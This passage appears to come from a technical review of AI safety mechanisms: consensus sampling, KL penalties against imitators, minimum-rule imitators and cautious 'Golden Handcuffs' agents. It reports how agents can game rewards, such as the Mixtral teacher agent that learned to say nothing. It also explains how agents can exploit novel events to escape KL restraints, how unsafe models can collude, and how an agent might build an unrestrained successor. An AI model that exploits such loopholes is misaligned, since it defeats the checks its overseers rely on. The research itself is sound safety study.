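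### A version that always answers

Cui, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, object that frequent abstention makes consensus sampling less useful. Their variant, first released in December 2025, never abstains. After R failed attempts, it keeps up to s of the rejected responses, those that had the best chance of acceptance. For each of these, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities that the models assign to it, then returns the response with the largest total.

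This raises the limit on risk by (1 − Z)^R times the risk of the forced answer. In the earlier example, all five attempts fail 3 per cent of the time. The forced answer is then harmful in 46 per cent of cases, because the third model's certainty counts in its favour. The total risk rises from 1.9 to 3.3 per cent.

In Cui and colleagues' simulations, the original algorithm abstained in most runs. The extra term's factor (1 − Z)^R was therefore far from negligible, although they treat the term as negligible when R is large. They based the safe models on the outputs of real language models and simulated the unsafe ones by distorting those outputs. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* reports how often each algorithm returned an answer from a safe model and how often it abstained, so the remaining runs must have returned an answer from an unsafe model.

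| Result (% of runs) | Original | Variant | Original, unsafe models colluding | Variant, unsafe models colluding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from a safe model | 20.4 | 82.9 | 1.5 | 67.9 |
| Answer from an unsafe model | 7.8 | 17.1 | 15.6 | 32.1 |
| No answer | 71.8 | 0 | 83.0 | 0 |

The variant gave far more answers from safe models, but also about twice as many from unsafe ones. It suits a task where having no answer is a serious problem and a bad answer is tolerable. It doesn't suit the agent with only one car, which must avoid bad answers even if that means getting no answer. These figures are only a rough measure of safety, because an unsafe model can write a harmless response that the safe models would have given too.

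### Restraining an agent with an imitator

An imitator can at best match its demonstrator. Reinforcement learning can surpass the demonstrator by adjusting a policy to earn more reward. But developers can rarely express everything they want in a reward, so the behaviour that earns the most may be bad. A common safeguard is to penalise KL(agent‖imitator), where the imitator is a language model trained only to predict text.

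KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. An agent that always does something the imitator would do with probability p has a divergence of ln(1/p). A budget of 10 nats therefore lets the agent always do something the imitator would do in one of about 22,000 (e¹⁰) runs.

If the imitator were the demonstrator itself, any finite KL budget would stop the agent from doing anything the demonstrator never does. A Bayesian imitator doesn't guarantee this, because learning keeps only KL(demonstrator‖imitator) small, which still allows the imitator to give some probability to actions the demonstrator never takes. In the earlier example, the driver never swerves but the imitator swerves with probability 0.01, so an agent can make one swerve certain by using ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats of its budget.

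Cohen and colleagues proved in their 2024 paper that this loophole becomes very large after any event that has never happened before. They consider an ideal imitator whose models include every computable policy, where each extra bit of program length halves a policy's prior weight. The proof has four steps.

1. Give every demonstrator model a twin. The twin makes the same predictions until the new event happens, and from then on predicts the actions of an agent that pursues nearly the maximum reward.
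2. The twin's program needs only Δ extra bits, to describe the event, the reward and how to maximise it. Its prior weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
3. Before the event, each model and its twin predict the same actions, so no amount of demonstration changes the ratio of their weights.
4. When the event happens, the twins together have at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The agent can therefore pursue nearly maximum reward from then on, for a single cost of at most Δ ln 2 nats.

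If Δ is 100, the agent's divergence from the imitator is at most 69 nats, whether the agent goes on for a thousand steps or a billion. The demonstrator's good character doesn't matter, since the demonstrations contain no evidence about what happens after the event. An agent under such a limit can copy the imitator until something new happens, and then use all the divergence it is allowed.

More demonstrations help very little. Some simple events occur during them and are no longer new, so the next new event takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of its description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, reaching step ten billion is a new event with a very short description.

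The theorem shows that a policy with a small KL divergence from the imitator exists, but it doesn't show that a real agent would find it. Δ also includes the description length of a number that depends on the imitator's probability for the whole history so far, although the agent can make this number simpler by accepting slightly less than the maximum reward. Also, no real language model considers every computable policy.

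Measuring distance differently doesn't help. A limit of 0.01 on total variation distance would allow the agent a 1 per cent chance of doing something the demonstrator would never do. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even if the agent is kept close to a perfect copy of the demonstrator.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

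Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument in 2024 with Mixtral-8x7B, then a nearly state-of-the-art language model. In a 256-token conversation, an agent wrote the teacher's lines, and the unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's and also served as the imitator. The agent's reward was another program's score of how positive each of the student's replies sounded. Because a fixed penalty per token was hard to tune, the researchers built the agent's network so that its total divergence from the imitator couldn't exceed a budget of 10 or 20 nats.

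The agent learned to say nothing. If the student also said nothing, the scoring program treated the empty reply as neutral and gave it half the maximum reward. Most of the agent's divergence from Mixtral came in the first few replies, because Mixtral tends to continue a run of empty replies once it has begun. When allowed 20 nats of divergence, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation.

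GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It preferred the original model to the 20-nat agent in 88.7 per cent of pairs, the original model to the 10-nat agent in 84.7 per cent, and the 10-nat agent to the 20-nat agent in 82.3 per cent. It also rated the original model more complex or unpredictable than the 20-nat agent in 96 per cent of pairs.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would say nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the imitator while moving more than 10 nats from the people whose writing the imitator had learned to predict. When the conversation was twice as long but the total budget was unchanged, empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. A limit on the average divergence per token can therefore be misleading,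 since 0.01 nats per token comes to 100 nats over 10,000 tokens.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can switch an imitator to simple behaviour that people rarely show while staying within a small KL budget. It doesn't test whether reward-seeking is itself simple enough for an imitator to assign it much probability, because silence is simple for other reasons. It also covers only one model and one crude reward, with three training runs at each budget. The researchers discarded a fourth 10-nat run because it had learned too little.

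### How the minimum rule closes the gap

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the agent's divergence from an imitator that follows the minimum rule. While the true model is in the top set, the imitator's probability for each action is never higher than the demonstrator's. Therefore ln(agent/imitator) is never lower than ln(agent/demonstrator), and KL(agent‖imitator) ≥ KL(agent‖demonstrator).

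If the agent stays within a given budget relative to this imitator, it also stays within that budget relative to the demonstrator. The twins don't weaken this guarantee, because a model in the top set can only lower the imitator's probabilities. In the earlier puddle example, the true model passes on the left with probability 0.8, so an agent that always goes left diverges from the driver by 0.22 nats per puddle. The divergence would be only 0.15 nats if measured against the mixture, which gives passing on the left a probability of 0.86, but the minimum rule with α = 0.01 counts the full 0.22.

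The imitator's probabilities may add up to much less than 1, or to zero, for example on the verge of the road. The agent then can't act within any finite budget, so it must be able to query the demonstrator.

Even an exact budget gives weak protection against rare events. If the demonstrator would cause an accident once in 22,000 runs, an agent with a budget of 10 nats could cause it every time. To limit the agent's probability of causing the accident to at most about 5 per cent, the demonstrator's probability would have to be around 10⁻¹⁰⁰. As with the bounds for the imitator acting alone, the strong guarantee is for things the demonstrator would never do.

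The restraint also limits what the agent can achieve. The agent can reliably do what the demonstrator would manage only with a lot of luck, but it can't use a method the demonstrator would never try, even for a purpose the demonstrator would welcome. Cohen and colleagues accept this limit and aim for performance that is somewhat superhuman and not catastrophic.

### Attempts to build cautious agents

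Cohen and colleagues couldn't test their remedy because nobody knew how to approximate the minimum-rule imitator efficiently. They thought an ensemble of networks might be a step towards it, but they were reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible unless there was a strong argument that the ensemble covered every important possibility. Networks with similar training may make the same errors.

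Later work has reduced the memory and computation that ensembles need, but has used them for other purposes. *POETS* (2026) describes a set of language-model policies that share most of one network and differ only in separate branches, so training them takes about as much memory and computation as training a single policy with a standard method. The ensemble represents uncertainty about rewards, not about a demonstrator. To explore, the method picks one policy at random at each decision and follows it. A minimum-rule imitator would instead have to compare the policies and take each action with no more than the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it.

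Another approach is to make the reward more cautious. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) further trains a reward model, the network that scores an agent's responses, so that it doesn't overrate them. Agents did much better with a KL penalty than without one when they used the ordinary reward model, but with the pessimistic model they did better without the penalty, even though they moved far from the imitator. This is evidence that a better reward can reduce the need for an imitator in ordinary use, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid actions no demonstrator would take.

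*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proves a guarantee of that kind for an agent that maximises expected reward without a KL penalty. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a terrible reward of −L. Long experience of good rewards makes the agent confident that −L won't occur in familiar situations. After something new, it can't rule out receiving −L for ever. A demonstrator takes over whenever the agent's expected reward falls to −1 or below.

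With L = 999, a 0.2 per cent chance that −L follows for ever is enough to trigger this. If L is large enough, the agent never causes a given event before a demonstrator has caused it. The L required doubles with each extra bit in the event's shortest description. As with Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, the proof relies on models of the world that fit all experience so far but predict disaster after the new event.

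The agent also hands over control at random times, to learn from what the demonstrators do. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that it eventually does at least about as well as the best of them at almost every step. The share of steps with a demonstrator in control approaches zero, but slowly. If the agent discounts rewards by 1 per cent per step, the schedule in their theorem still has demonstrators acting about 70 per cent of the time after a million steps, and about 4 per cent after a trillion. The agent also hands over control for safety. With L at one million and a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ on the true world, the expected number of these additional handovers is at most about 7 billion, or nearly nine years' worth at ALVINN's 25 decisions a second.

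The agent isn't computable, and Ebtekar and Cohen leave approximations and experiments to future work. The agent also treats good and bad new events alike, so it would hold back from achievements beyond its demonstrators' abilities as well as from disasters. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that even a working version might build a successor without the same restraint, and a demonstrator who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.
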